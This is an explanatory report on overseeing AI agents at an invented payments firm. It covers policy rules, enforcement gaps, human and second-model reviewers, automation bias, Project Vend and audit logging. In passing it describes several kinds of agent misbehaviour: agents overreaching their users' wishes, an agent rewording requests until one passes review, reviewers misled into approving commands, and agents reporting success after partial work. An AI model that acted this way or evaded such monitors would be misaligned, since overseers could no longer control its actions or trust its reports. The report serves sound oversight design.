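Rules with memory also catch mistakes unrelated to totals. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a customer, gets the account number wrong in the next step, and sends money to a stranger. The payments firm's agent could make a similar mistake when releasing an account. Suppose it examines account 48213, decides that the account is legitimate, and then requests the release of 48231, which belongs to a suspected fraudster. The account exists, the agent may release accounts, and the sum is below the cap of 10,000, so a check on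 this request alone finds nothing wrong. A rule with memory would permit the release only if the agent had looked up that same account within the past hour. AWS's documentation includes a sample rule of this kind for transfers.

That sample is written in Dogwood. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Dogwood rules can check whether an event occurred within a period, how often it occurred, how many different values it involved, and what the amounts add up to. Approvals have to match in detail, because otherwise approval to sell one block of shares could let through the sale of another. In another AWS sample, an agent may sell shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock and the same number of shares in the previous hour.

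Running totals can fail when an agent takes several actions at once. InfoQ describes three transfers of 2,000 dollars that arrive together under a cap of 5,000. If the rule counts only completed transfers, the total is still zero when each one is checked, so all three go through. Counting requests instead would block the third. The payments firm faces the same risk when several copies of its agent work in parallel near the cap of 80. The enforcement point should add each action to the total before it runs the tool, and subtract it if the tool fails.

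Checks that rely on memory can slow down as the history grows, and Dogwood's rules with memory lose the mathematical analysis that Cedar offers. These rules also need a reliable log with correct times, durable storage and consistent names. The payments firm could limit these problems by keeping the rules that need no memory in plain Cedar, where it can still analyse them.

Tether, the system that Sistla and colleagues built, uses labels as its memory instead. It marks each file as, for example, "public" or "sensitive" and updates the labels as data moves. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies the company's inventory into the same file, and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the copied data has made the report sensitive. To see what a command does, Tether runs it in a disposable copy of the file system,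 records every file and network operation, and applies the changes to the real system only if the rules permit them. Sistla and colleagues also used a proof checker to verify seven properties of their rules, for instance that secret data never reaches an outside address. The proofs assume that Tether interprets each command correctly.

Tether's perfect score on the 344 harmful runs probably overstates how well it would do elsewhere. The researchers refined its rules using runs from the same benchmarks, so the rules might do worse on new material. The test also left out background programs and database queries, which Tether can block altogether but can't follow in detail. A payments agent works mostly in databases. The idea of labels would apply to such an agent too, but the results were measured in software engineering.

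### Actions that never reach the enforcement point

Even a sound rule has no effect on an action that bypasses it. This can happen without an attack. A developer may connect a repair tool directly to the account system for a test and forget to remove the connection, or a tool with permission to write files may also be able to open network connections.

To measure this gap, Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's software can act, including calls to remote tools, direct network connections and background programs that keep running after a task. They compare eight arrangements, from no control to control in the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles file and network operations. By their analysis, a simple gateway between the agent and its remote tools checks one of the 15 paths. A gateway that also handles local tools checks three, and permission checks inside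 the agent's own software cover five. A control in the kernel could cover 13, but it has access only to technical details such as file names and addresses, which don't reveal that an agent is about to block a customer.

The researchers then ran 15 scripted actions under each arrangement, without a language model, and compared the controls' records with those of an independent sensor in the kernel. A gateway and built-in permissions together checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, including file writes and direct network connections, took effect unchecked in every run. The kernel control they tested checked seven actions and missed eight, including all the tool calls.

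These runs covered only four of the 15 paths, and the figures for the other 11 come from analysis. An action counts as "checked" if it passed through a control, even if the control made the wrong decision. The result is still useful to a firm that has bought a gateway and believes it has covered everything.

For the payments firm, the simplest remedy is to remove the other paths. Its agent needs only a handful of named tools, not a command line or open internet access. In the tests by Toyoda and colleagues, a network rule that closed all routes except the gateway stopped both direct connections. Before each run, they also send one action that the rules must refuse, and continue only if the control refuses it and records the refusal. The firm could do the same every morning and whenever someone adds a tool.

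### How text filters differ

Many products sold as guardrails are filters that screen text for abuse, personal data or suspicious instructions. A filter usually gives the text a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which it acts. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes how Amazon's filter returns a number between 0 and 1, which a policy rule compares with a threshold.

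A filter would pass the request "block account 48213 because of repeated transfers to new recipients" even if the account belonged to the firm's best customer, because the wording is harmless and the filter lacks the facts that would reveal the mistake. The four rules can count blocks exactly, but they would not catch another customer's address in the agent's letter to the phone shop. The firm therefore needs a filter for what its agent writes to customers as well as rules for what the agent does to their accounts.

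Sistla and colleagues accept a similar limit for Tether. They estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require judging content, such as whether a permitted change to a program is malicious, and that no formal rule system could handle those runs.

### What enforcement costs

Simple checks add little delay. Wang and colleagues report that their rules add milliseconds, which hardly matters when the model takes seconds to answer. Tether's tracing slowed the researchers' experiments considerably, but a firm whose agent uses only named tools doesn't need to trace commands. For the payments firm, most of the delay would come from requests that wait for a person.

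Refusals of legitimate work are a bigger problem. In the robot tests by Wang and colleagues, the share of safe tasks that the agent completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one success in 13. In their coding tests, the rules flagged 333 programs across all categories, and the researchers judged 58 of these harmless on inspection. Tether stopped 74 of the 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, which a firm might well want to stop. In another 17, a broad search had opened secret files in passing.

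A low rate of false alarms can still mean that most refusals are mistaken. If a rule in the invented firm stopped all eight of the week's wrongful blocks and 4.7% of the 392 justified ones, it would stop about 26 blocks, of which about 18 were justified. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the agent can do after a refusal. If it can hold the suspicious payment and collect more evidence, a mistaken refusal may cause only a day's delay.

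Rules also become outdated. If the firm recalculates its top 1% once a year, a customer who grows quickly in February can go ten months without the protection of the approval rule. A cap of 80 becomes too tight if the number of customers doubles. Software changes are harder to notice. If a developer renames the field that holds the customer's class, a rule that forbids certain blocks may silently stop applying. A rule that permits blocks only for customers marked "ordinary" fails more safely, because without the field it permits no blocks and employees soon complain. Cedar can detect many such errors by comparing the rules with the current descriptions of the tools. The firm should also give each rule an owner and a review date.

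### Replaying a new rule on past records

Before a firm switches on a new rule, it can test the rule on past requests. Sistla and colleagues evaluated Tether this way, replaying recorded runs step by step in a copy of the original environment. A payments firm can do this more easily because it needs only the facts of each request to test its rules, not a working copy of every system.

Suppose the firm wants to introduce the evidence rule. It takes the past 13 weeks of action records, puts the requests in time order, and runs the old and new rules over them. Each request must include the facts as they stood at that moment, because today's customer database might contain evidence that arrived after the block. If a rule involves totals, the replay must keep its own running totals, because a block that the new rule refuses no longer counts towards the day's 80.

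The firm then looks at the requests on which the two sets of rules disagree. All the figures here are invented.

| Result of the replay | Number |
|---|---|
| Blocks of ordinary customers in 13 weeks | 5,174 |
| Blocks the new rule would have refused | 500 |
| Refused blocks that employees re-examine, chosen at random | 100 |
| Wrongful blocks among these 100 | 10 |
| Estimated wrongful blocks among the 500 | 50 |
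| Estimated justified blocks among the 500 | 450 |

A wrongful block of an ordinary customer costs the firm 150, so the rule would have saved about 7,500. It would also have refused 450 justified blocks. The rule saves money overall if each of these refusals leads to less than about 17 in additional fraud. With only 100 cases re-examined, the true share of wrongful blocks could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%, which puts the break-even point between about 8 and 33 per refusal. If the firm's estimate of the extra fraud falls inside that range, employees should check more cases before anyone decides on the rule.

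A replay can't show how the agent would have responded to a refusal. It might have found a second piece of evidence and obtained the block an hour later, or it might have repeated the same request 20 times. After a circuit breaker trips in the replay, the rest of that day's record describes events that would not have happened. The firm also can't replay everything. Sistla and colleagues had to exclude runs that relied on outside services they could not imitate. A firm that adjusts a rule until it performs well on old records should also set aside some weeks of records and test the final version on those.

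The mathematical comparison of Cedar rules covers every possible request, including kinds that have never occurred, but doesn't measure how common they are. A replay provides those numbers for past requests. After both, the firm can run the new rule for two weeks in a trial mode, in which the enforcement point records what the rule would have decided but still acts on the old rules. The trial shows how the rule handles current cases, but the firm won't see how the agent reacts to a refusal until it enforces the rule, perhaps on 5% of cases at first.

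## Having single actions reviewed by people or a second model

When the payments firm's agent asks to block a high-value customer, the request waits at an approval gate. The calculation for that gate assumed a reviewer who catches 70% of wrong blocks. If the other invented figures stay the same, the gate costs more than it saves when the reviewer catches fewer than 15%. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a test in which people approving a coding agent's actions caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Account reviews differ from coding in several ways, but a firm can't assume that a gate works just because a person reviews the requests.

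### What the reviewer needs on the screen

Suppose the agent asks to block a wine importer, one of the invented firm's high-value customers. A poorly designed review screen shows "Block account 51907: suspected fraud, confidence 94%" above a large approval button. The reviewer can approve the block in two seconds or spend half an hour collecting the records needed to check it.

A better screen states the effect of an action, for example that a block would stop the importer's payments in both directions, including Friday's wages. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of failures by agents that work with files, and links 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

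The reviewer also needs the evidence for and against the action, with links to the records. The importer's turnover has tripled in a month, and it has paid six new recipients. But its turnover also tripled before last Christmas, and the company register lists five of the recipients as vineyards. An ordinary program, rather than the agent, should fetch this history, along with earlier alerts and how they ended, because the agent will leave out any fact it has overlooked.

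The agent's own explanation should get less space on the screen than the records. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) evaluates an agent that investigates fraud cases and can depart from a statistical classifier's result. Its coherent justifications for doing so created misplaced confidence and did not indicate better judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) notes that the probability a model assigns to its words is not the probability that its conclusion is correct. The firm should therefore remove the "94%" from the screen unless it has checked that about 94% of past blocks with that score were right.

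The reviewer should see what would happen if they waited, alongside the evidence. If the agent has already put the suspicious payment on hold until tomorrow afternoon, the reviewer has time to phone the importer. A reviewer who doesn't know about the hold may approve the block for fear that the payment will go through.

Reviewers must have a real option to refuse an action. They should be able to choose a milder measure or ask for more evidence, and refusing should take no more effort than approving. If only refusals require a written reason, busy reviewers will approve. The same happens if managers ask about every refusal that let a fraudster through but never about an approval that drove a customer away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar choice in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where a person can confirm an action or take back control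 and change the action's details. It also says the agent should resume only after an explicit, recorded decision.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide before seeing it. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. The firm could show reviewers the importer's records and ask for a provisional decision before revealing the agent's proposal. This takes longer, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* warns that compulsory checks can become a formality or make people more attached to a mistaken first view.

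### Approving, cancelling or checking later

A person can approve an action before it happens, cancel it during a delay, or check it afterwards. The examples in this table are from the invented firm.

| Timing | If nobody looks at the case | Where it suits the payments firm |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | The action does not happen | Blocks on high-value customers |
| Delay with a chance to cancel | The action happens when the delay ends | Larger releases, where an hour's wait costs little |
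| Check afterwards | The action has already happened | Requests for documents, short holds, most ordinary blocks |

A delay takes less staff time than approval because nobody has to act on the clear cases. But if the queue grows too long to read, every action in it goes through. If the action is a block, the customer could send an invoice during the delay. A fraudster would get the same warning, so the suspicious payment should stay on hold in the meantime.

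Reviewing actions afterwards works best when the firm can undo them and something identifies the cases that need review. For example, OpenAI says that when a security alert flags unusual activity by its coding agent on a computer, a second AI agent examines the logs of the request, tool calls and approvals, then passes its analysis to the security team.

Experienced users of coding agents seem to prefer stepping in during the work to approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, the stretches of work between a user's messages. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, though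 the default setting may explain part of the rise in automatic approval, because it is cautious and users have to change it to give the agent more freedom. Stepping in during the work suits a developer who is watching and can restore a file. It is less useful when nobody notices a mistake until the harm is done, for example when a florist has already been left unable to pay for a delivery.

### The reviewer's workload

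At 6 minutes each, the firm's 400 weekly blocks would take 40 hours to review, a full-time job. Reviewing only the 2 high-value blocks would take 12 minutes. Adding the 40 or so ordinary customers who show signs of hardship would bring the total to about 4 hours.

If 2% of the blocks are wrong, a reviewer who checks all 400 each week sees only 8 errors, so agreeing becomes a habit. A reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each block and approved them all would be right 98% of the time and finish the week's work in a little over two hours. A reviewer who handles only the high-value blocks stays more alert but sees about two wrong ones a year, too few to learn to recognize them.

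*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines as cases accumulate. It concludes that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make the system less safe, and that the safest amount of review is less than full review. These results come from modelling, not from observing people, but the invented firm's figures illustrate how the effect could arise. Without review, the expected loss from wrong blocks is about 2,274 a week: 600 from high-value customers, 600 from customers with signs of hardship (including their lost wages), and 1,074 from everyone else. An alert reviewer who handles only the first 42 cases and catches 70% of the errors prevents a loss of 840. A reviewer of all 400 cases must catch at least 37% of the errors to prevent more.

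### Following a machine's advice against the evidence

Automation bias could push the share of errors caught well below 70%. The most detailed experiments on it come from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. After seeing the advice, they changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, from wrong to right in 29 and from right to wrong in 38 (7% of all assessments). Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

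*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that had much worse results. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms after being shown suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The two experiments are hard to compare because the 7% includes cases where the advice was right. The pathologists had also formed their own opinion first, which may have protected them from wrong advice.

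Training may help people reject incorrect AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with West Point military cadets. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. The cadets did not seem correspondingly more willing to accept correct advice.

The bias also appears weaker among professionals doing their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts on tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence or none. In a clinical trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes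 of doctors with and without its help. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong.

The firm's reviewers would be trained staff doing their own job, which is encouraging. But people defer more to a machine when its answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A reviewer who has to open five systems to check one block is therefore probably more likely to defer to the machine than one who has the records on the screen.

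### How often people approve agents' requests

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Approving 97% of requests is not in itself proof of carelessness, since a perfect reviewer at the payments firm would approve 98% of blocks. People seem to read more closely when a request covers a whole piece of work, although plans also leave more room for differences of taste.

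Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people pay attention to permission prompts. In each session, one prompt was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People guarding their own work might do better, because the testers had no projects of their own at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the automatic alternative to these prompts.

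*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives a less extreme figure. With ordinary human approval, participants let through 96 of 238 actions (40%) in which an agent overreached. Participants who had written permission rules beforehand let through 133 of 199 (67%). Their rules had already determined which actions they saw, so the comparison does not show that writing rules makes people careless.

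Many users eventually stop reviewing the agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that in 80 of its 290 failure reports, the user had let all actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session.

Almost all of these figures come from coding or similar computer work, and they may not apply to account reviews. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent's user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, whereas the payments firm's reviewer has no other task to finish. However, a developer often discovers within minutes that a command deleted the wrong file, while a wrongly blocked customer may leave without complaining. The evidence about an account is also more ambiguous than a command to delete a database.

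If the firm's reviewer did no better than Anthropic's testers, reviewing a high-value block would save about 41 and cost 45. If holding the suspicious payment cut expected fraud during the wait from 40 to 5, the total cost would fall from 45 to 10, and the review would pay for itself even if the reviewer caught only one wrong block in 30.

### A second model as reviewer

A second model can review actions without tiring. In Anthropic's test, Claude Code's auto mode, which uses such a model, stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands, regardless of session length. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) finds it plausible that the model does better than people facing constant prompts. But he points out that 11% would still get through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to malicious instructions.

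Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. A fast filter checks the rest, giving a one-word verdict and erring towards blocking. The model reasons at length only about the actions the filter flags, which saves computation because most actions pass.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own words so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also removes the results that tools return, because a web page or file may contain hidden instructions.

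The payments firm can remove the agent's explanation too, but its reviewer needs the payment history to judge whether a block is justified. The enforcement point should fetch those records from the firm's databases and mark the customer's letters as untrusted text. The firm can also instruct the second model to look for an innocent explanation, so that it doesn't repeat the agent's search for signs of fraud.

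On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full procedure stopped 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, the filter missed 6.6% and the full procedure 17%. With only 52 cases, the full procedure's true miss rate could plausibly be 10% or almost 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

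*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar reviewer at OpenAI. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review because they went beyond the agent's restricted environment. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7, and in 4 of those 7 cases the agent found a safer way to continue. In a separate test on artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent had exceeded its user's wishes. Testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and the researchers caution against treating it as a security guarantee.

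Results are much worse on unclear cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped and stopped 19.8% of the permitted ones. Some of the forbidden actions never reached the reviewing model, which missed 70.3% of those that did. The summary is second-hand, but the test cases are more like suspicious accounts than a plainly destructive command is.

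The next table applies these rates to the invented firm's 400 weekly blocks, of which 8 are wrong. An employee spends 6 minutes on each block that the second model stops.

| Assumed error rates | Wrong blocks stopped (of 8) | Justified blocks stopped (of 392) | Employee's time per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fast filter alone | 7.5 | 33 | 4.1 hours |
| Anthropic, full procedure | 6.6 | 1.6 | 49 minutes |
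| BestHub, stress test | 1.5 | 78 | 7.9 hours |

At the earlier assumption of 0.5 per case, the model's own work would cost 200 a week, compared with 2,000 for employees to review everything. The firm can judge whether that is good value only by testing the model on its own past cases to see which row is closest to the truth.

The firm also needs a rule for repeated refusals, because an agent may keep rewording a request until one version passes. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the system interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A person can override a refusal. If the reviewing model doesn't answer in time, the system reports this separately from refusals, because a missing answer doesn't show that the action is unsafe.

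### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

A second model adds little if it fails on the same cases as the agent. If the agent mistakes the wine importer's Christmas trade for fraud, a copy of the same model with the same records may well make the same mistake. Vaughan (2026), discussing data on code reviews, reports that an AI reviewer from the same product as the code's author leaves fewer comments than one from a different product. This is a reason to test whether the agent and its reviewer miss the same errors, though fewer comments don't prove that the reviewer misses more of them.

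Even a person and a model can fail on the same cases. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers, auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and people refused only 6 of those. If their failures had been unrelated, people would have refused about 16. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

A reviewing model from another developer may make different mistakes from the agent's, though both could have learned from much of the same text. Giving the reviewer different evidence may help more. For example, if the agent looks only at a wine importer's own account history, the reviewer could compare that importer with others.

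### Project Vend

Anthropic's Project Vend experiment provides a small test of supervision by a similar model. An agent called Claudius ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office, with help from the AI safety company Andon Labs. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, most of whom were Anthropic employees.

In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Anthropic reports that it priced metal cubes below cost, gave items away and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had invented. It also passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online. After an employee questioned giving staff a discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, but offered them again within days.

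Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, a customer database, better web search and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius also had to follow a procedure for new products, checking the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting either. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up but were more realistic. The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks.

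Anthropic also added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the shop still lost some of that income in other ways. Neither agent objected to a contract to fix the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic says they shared many of the same blind spots.

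Anthropic considers the procedures among the most useful changes and thinks the supervisor, Cash, may have been a hindrance. The experiment can't separate their effects, because the models and tools also changed and employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. Still, the required price check brought new facts into each decision, while Cash mostly added another opinion from the same model.

Anthropic later let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try the setups from both phases. They talked an agent into giving away a games console, a live fish and its entire inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a later, more ambitious Andon Labs project, a San Francisco shop where an agent has a $100,000 budget and manages two human employees while the founders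 monitor its interactions.

### Checking the reviewers

Asking reviewers whether they are still paying attention is a poor way to find out. In a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that participants often did not notice when their oversight lapsed.

The payments firm can instead plant test cases. It takes a past block that it had to reverse, changes the identifying details and puts the case in the queue. The enforcement point takes no action on test cases, whatever the reviewer decides. Some tests should be justified blocks that look odd, because otherwise a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score. Reviewers should know that the firm runs tests, but not which cases are tests. The firm can give the same cases to a second model, and repeat them after each update.

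Real errors reach the high-value reviewer only about twice a year, so planting one error a week would give the reviewer regular practice. A reviewer who caught 35 of 50 planted errors in a year would have a measured catch rate of 70%, with a plausible range of 57% to 83%. That is precise enough to distinguish a good reviewer from one who approves almost everything, but not to rank two good reviewers. The measured rate is a reliable guide to performance on real errors only if the planted ones are as hard to spot.

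A firm can check its reviewers on real cases by having two people review the same block without seeing each other's decision, with a third settling any disagreement. The share of cases on which they agree is misleading, because two reviewers who each approved 98% of blocks at random would still agree on about 96% of them. The firm learns more from the disagreements, especially if the third person usually overrules the same reviewer.

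The system can also record how long each decision takes. Ten approvals in two minutes are a warning sign if a proper review takes six minutes, but if the system required a minimum time, reviewers would just leave the case open while they did something else. The times are more useful when combined with the results of the planted cases. If a reviewer misses errors mainly in the last hour of a shift, shorter shifts are a better remedy than another reminder to be careful.

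## Recording what the agent did and what followed

A reviewer at the payments firm judges one block at a time. To find out whether the agent blocks too many customers of one kind, the firm needs an action record for every action the agent requested. The firm often can't recover facts it didn't store at the time, so it has to choose the record's fields before it knows what its managers will ask.

### Why technical logs fall short

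Most business software already keeps technical logs. When the agent blocks the phone shop's account, the account system might log the time, the function "block account", the account number 48213, a status code for success and a duration of 300 milliseconds. An engineer can use this entry to check that the system works, but it would be the same whether the shop was fraudulent or honest.

A guide to monitoring agents from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) warns that an agent can finish a task with a status code indicating success after calling the wrong tool or using stale data. Its list of common failures includes calling the right tool with the wrong identifier and reporting success after doing only part of the job. These failures raise no error, so ordinary error monitoring misses them.

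Managers' reports depend on who the customer was, how much revenue they brought in, what evidence the agent used, which rule allowed the action, and which version of the agent requested it. They also depend on what happened to the customer after the block, which no system can log when the block occurs.

### A complete record of one block

This is the record for the phone shop in the invented example.

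| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action identifier | A-90417 |
| Time | 9 March 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Agent and version | account-review, 4.2 |
| Model requested; model that answered | model-a; model-a, January release |
| Prompt version; tool version; rules version | 31; 8; 12 |
| Customer identifier; account | C-10586; 48213 |
| Class and yearly revenue at the time | Ordinary; 480 |
| Action requested | Block account |
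| Evidence used | Bank report of a stolen card; identity document that does not match the company register (a reference to the stored copy of each) |
| Rule applied and decision | No rule stopped the block; allowed |
| Approver | None required |
| Stated reason | "Stolen card and false identity document" |
| Result | Account blocked at 10:42:08 |
| Trace identifier | T-55120 |
| *Filled in later* | |
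| Appeal | 12 March |
| Reversal | 18 March: the shop had changed its name, and the register entry was out of date |
| Customer lost | Yes: no payments in the 90 days after the reversal |
| Fraud confirmed | No, as of 16 June |

The upper part accurately records what happened on 9 March, but the block was still wrong. For a high-value customer, the approver field would hold the reviewer's identifier and the approval time.

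The enforcement point should write the first entry before it runs the tool and add the result afterwards. If the account system stops responding halfway, the record shows a requested block with an unknown result, which an employee can look into. If the enforcement point can't write the first entry, it should hold the action.

The later fields need a value for "not yet known". If an empty appeal field counts as "no appeal", last week's blocks will look better than last quarter's because customers have had less time to appeal. "Customer lost" also needs a fixed test, such as the 90 days in the example, so that employees fill it in the same way.

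### What the agent's stated reason is worth

The model writes the stated reason, which may not describe what produced the decision. When a model requests a block and then explains it, it generates the explanation like any other text, as a plausible continuation of the case so far. The phone shop's record lists a stolen card and a false document, but the decision might have depended on an old alert on the account or the shop's address. Technical records can't show which it was either, since they don't reveal what happens inside the model.

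The firm can test an agent's stated reason by running the case again without the evidence that reason cites. An agent can act differently on the same input, so a single rerun proves little. If the agent requests a block in 18 of 20 runs with the identity document and in 4 of 20 without it, the document clearly matters. If it still requests a block in 17 of 20 runs without the document, the firm should doubt the explanation. The test requires the original inputs and the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn.

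The field for the agent's stated reasons is still worth keeping, because an employee can check the factual claims in it against the evidence. But reports should not count those reasons as the causes of the agent's actions. AAIF similarly advises firms to generate task summaries from the technical record rather than the agent's own account.

### Traces and spans

An action record covers one action. A trace covers all the steps an agent took in one task, and consists of spans, each of which describes one step with its start, its duration and some details. Every span except the first also stores the identifier of the span it belongs under, so software can arrange them as a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* (2026) shows such a tree for a coding agent, with one span for the agent's whole task and spans for model calls and tool calls below it. In the invented firm, the trace for the phone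 shop might look like this:

```
invoke_agent account-review             37.0 s
    chat                                 6.2 s
    execute_tool look_up_account         0.4 s
    chat                                 9.1 s
    execute_tool look_up_register        0.8 s
    chat                                14.9 s
    execute_tool block_account           0.3 s
    chat                                 5.3 s
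```

Each "chat" is one call to the model. An investigator can follow the trace identifier from the action record to this tree and see that the agent checked the register once and never asked the shop for an explanation.

Traces also show when an agent got the right result by luck. AAIF cites *AgentLens*, a 2026 study of coding agents that classified 10.7% of the successful runs in its sample as lucky, for instance because the agent had retried blindly or skipped a check. Similarly, a payments agent could block a real fraudster after reading the wrong customer's history, and only the trace would show the mistake.

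Some faults that look like poor judgement have a technical cause. AAIF describes a sales agent that kept failing late in its work. Its developers discovered why only when they counted tokens and saw that the agent was loading so much raw text that it hit a usage limit.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common formats and software for technical records. Its 2025 post *AI Agent Observability* explains that the project began work on conventions for agents because vendors of agent software and monitoring tools used their own formats, which could tie a firm to one supplier.

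OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets the names and meanings of fields for recording what an agent does. It defines fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, and for the conversation's identifier. It has separate fields for the model the firm requested and the model that produced the response, because a request for "gpt-4" may go to a dated release such as "gpt-4-0613". The agent's version is required only when it is available, so a record can follow the conventions without it.

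For tool calls, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers the tool's name, type and description, an identifier for the call, and the type of any error. The software should not capture the call's arguments or result unless the firm asks for them. At the payments firm, the default span for a block would therefore show that the agent called "block_account" successfully, but would not include the account number.

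The tool-call fields do not include the customer's class or value, the business rule, the approver, or whether the action was right. The conventions do have a standard way to attach an evaluation result to a model's answer. Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that OpenTelemetry only carries this result and another system has to produce it. The firm could store a reviewer's verdict this way, but the action record is a better place because an appeal can end weeks after the trace has closed.

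The conventions were probably still in development at the end of 2026. In June, OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository, where they can change without waiting for the project's general releases. The old page, *Moved*, now only directs readers there. Wang, who works for the software vendor TrueFoundry, found that on 21 August the repository was marked "Development" and had no official release. The project's blog posts from 29 October to 16 November include one about applying the conventions to agent software, but no announcement of a stable version.

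A firm can still use the conventions if it is prepared for the names to change. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". A dashboard that still filtered on the old name would miss the new records. Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, warns in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that mismatched names produce zeros in dashboards without any error message. Groves also found a framework that used the right names but submitted every number as text, so the receiving system had to convert token counts before adding them up.

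### Adding the firm's own fields

A firm can add its own fields to a span next to the standard ones. A prefix keeps them from clashing with later versions of the conventions. The payments firm, here called "pay", might record the block like this:

```
gen_ai.operation.name     execute_tool
gen_ai.tool.name          block_account
gen_ai.tool.call.id       call_7731
pay.action.id             A-90417
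pay.customer.id           C-10586
pay.customer.class        ordinary
pay.tool.version          8
pay.rules.version         12
pay.decision              allow
```

The enforcement point should fill in the "pay" fields, because it has already fetched the customer's class from the firm's database. Wang advises firms to keep the standard fields as well, so general-purpose tools can still read the span.

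A developer who has to attach the customer identifier to each span separately will eventually forget one. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that OpenTelemetry's June specification introduced context-scoped attributes to address this. A program sets a field once at the start of a case, and every record made within that case inherits it. The feature is optional, and the OpenTelemetry libraries for each programming language still had to implement it.

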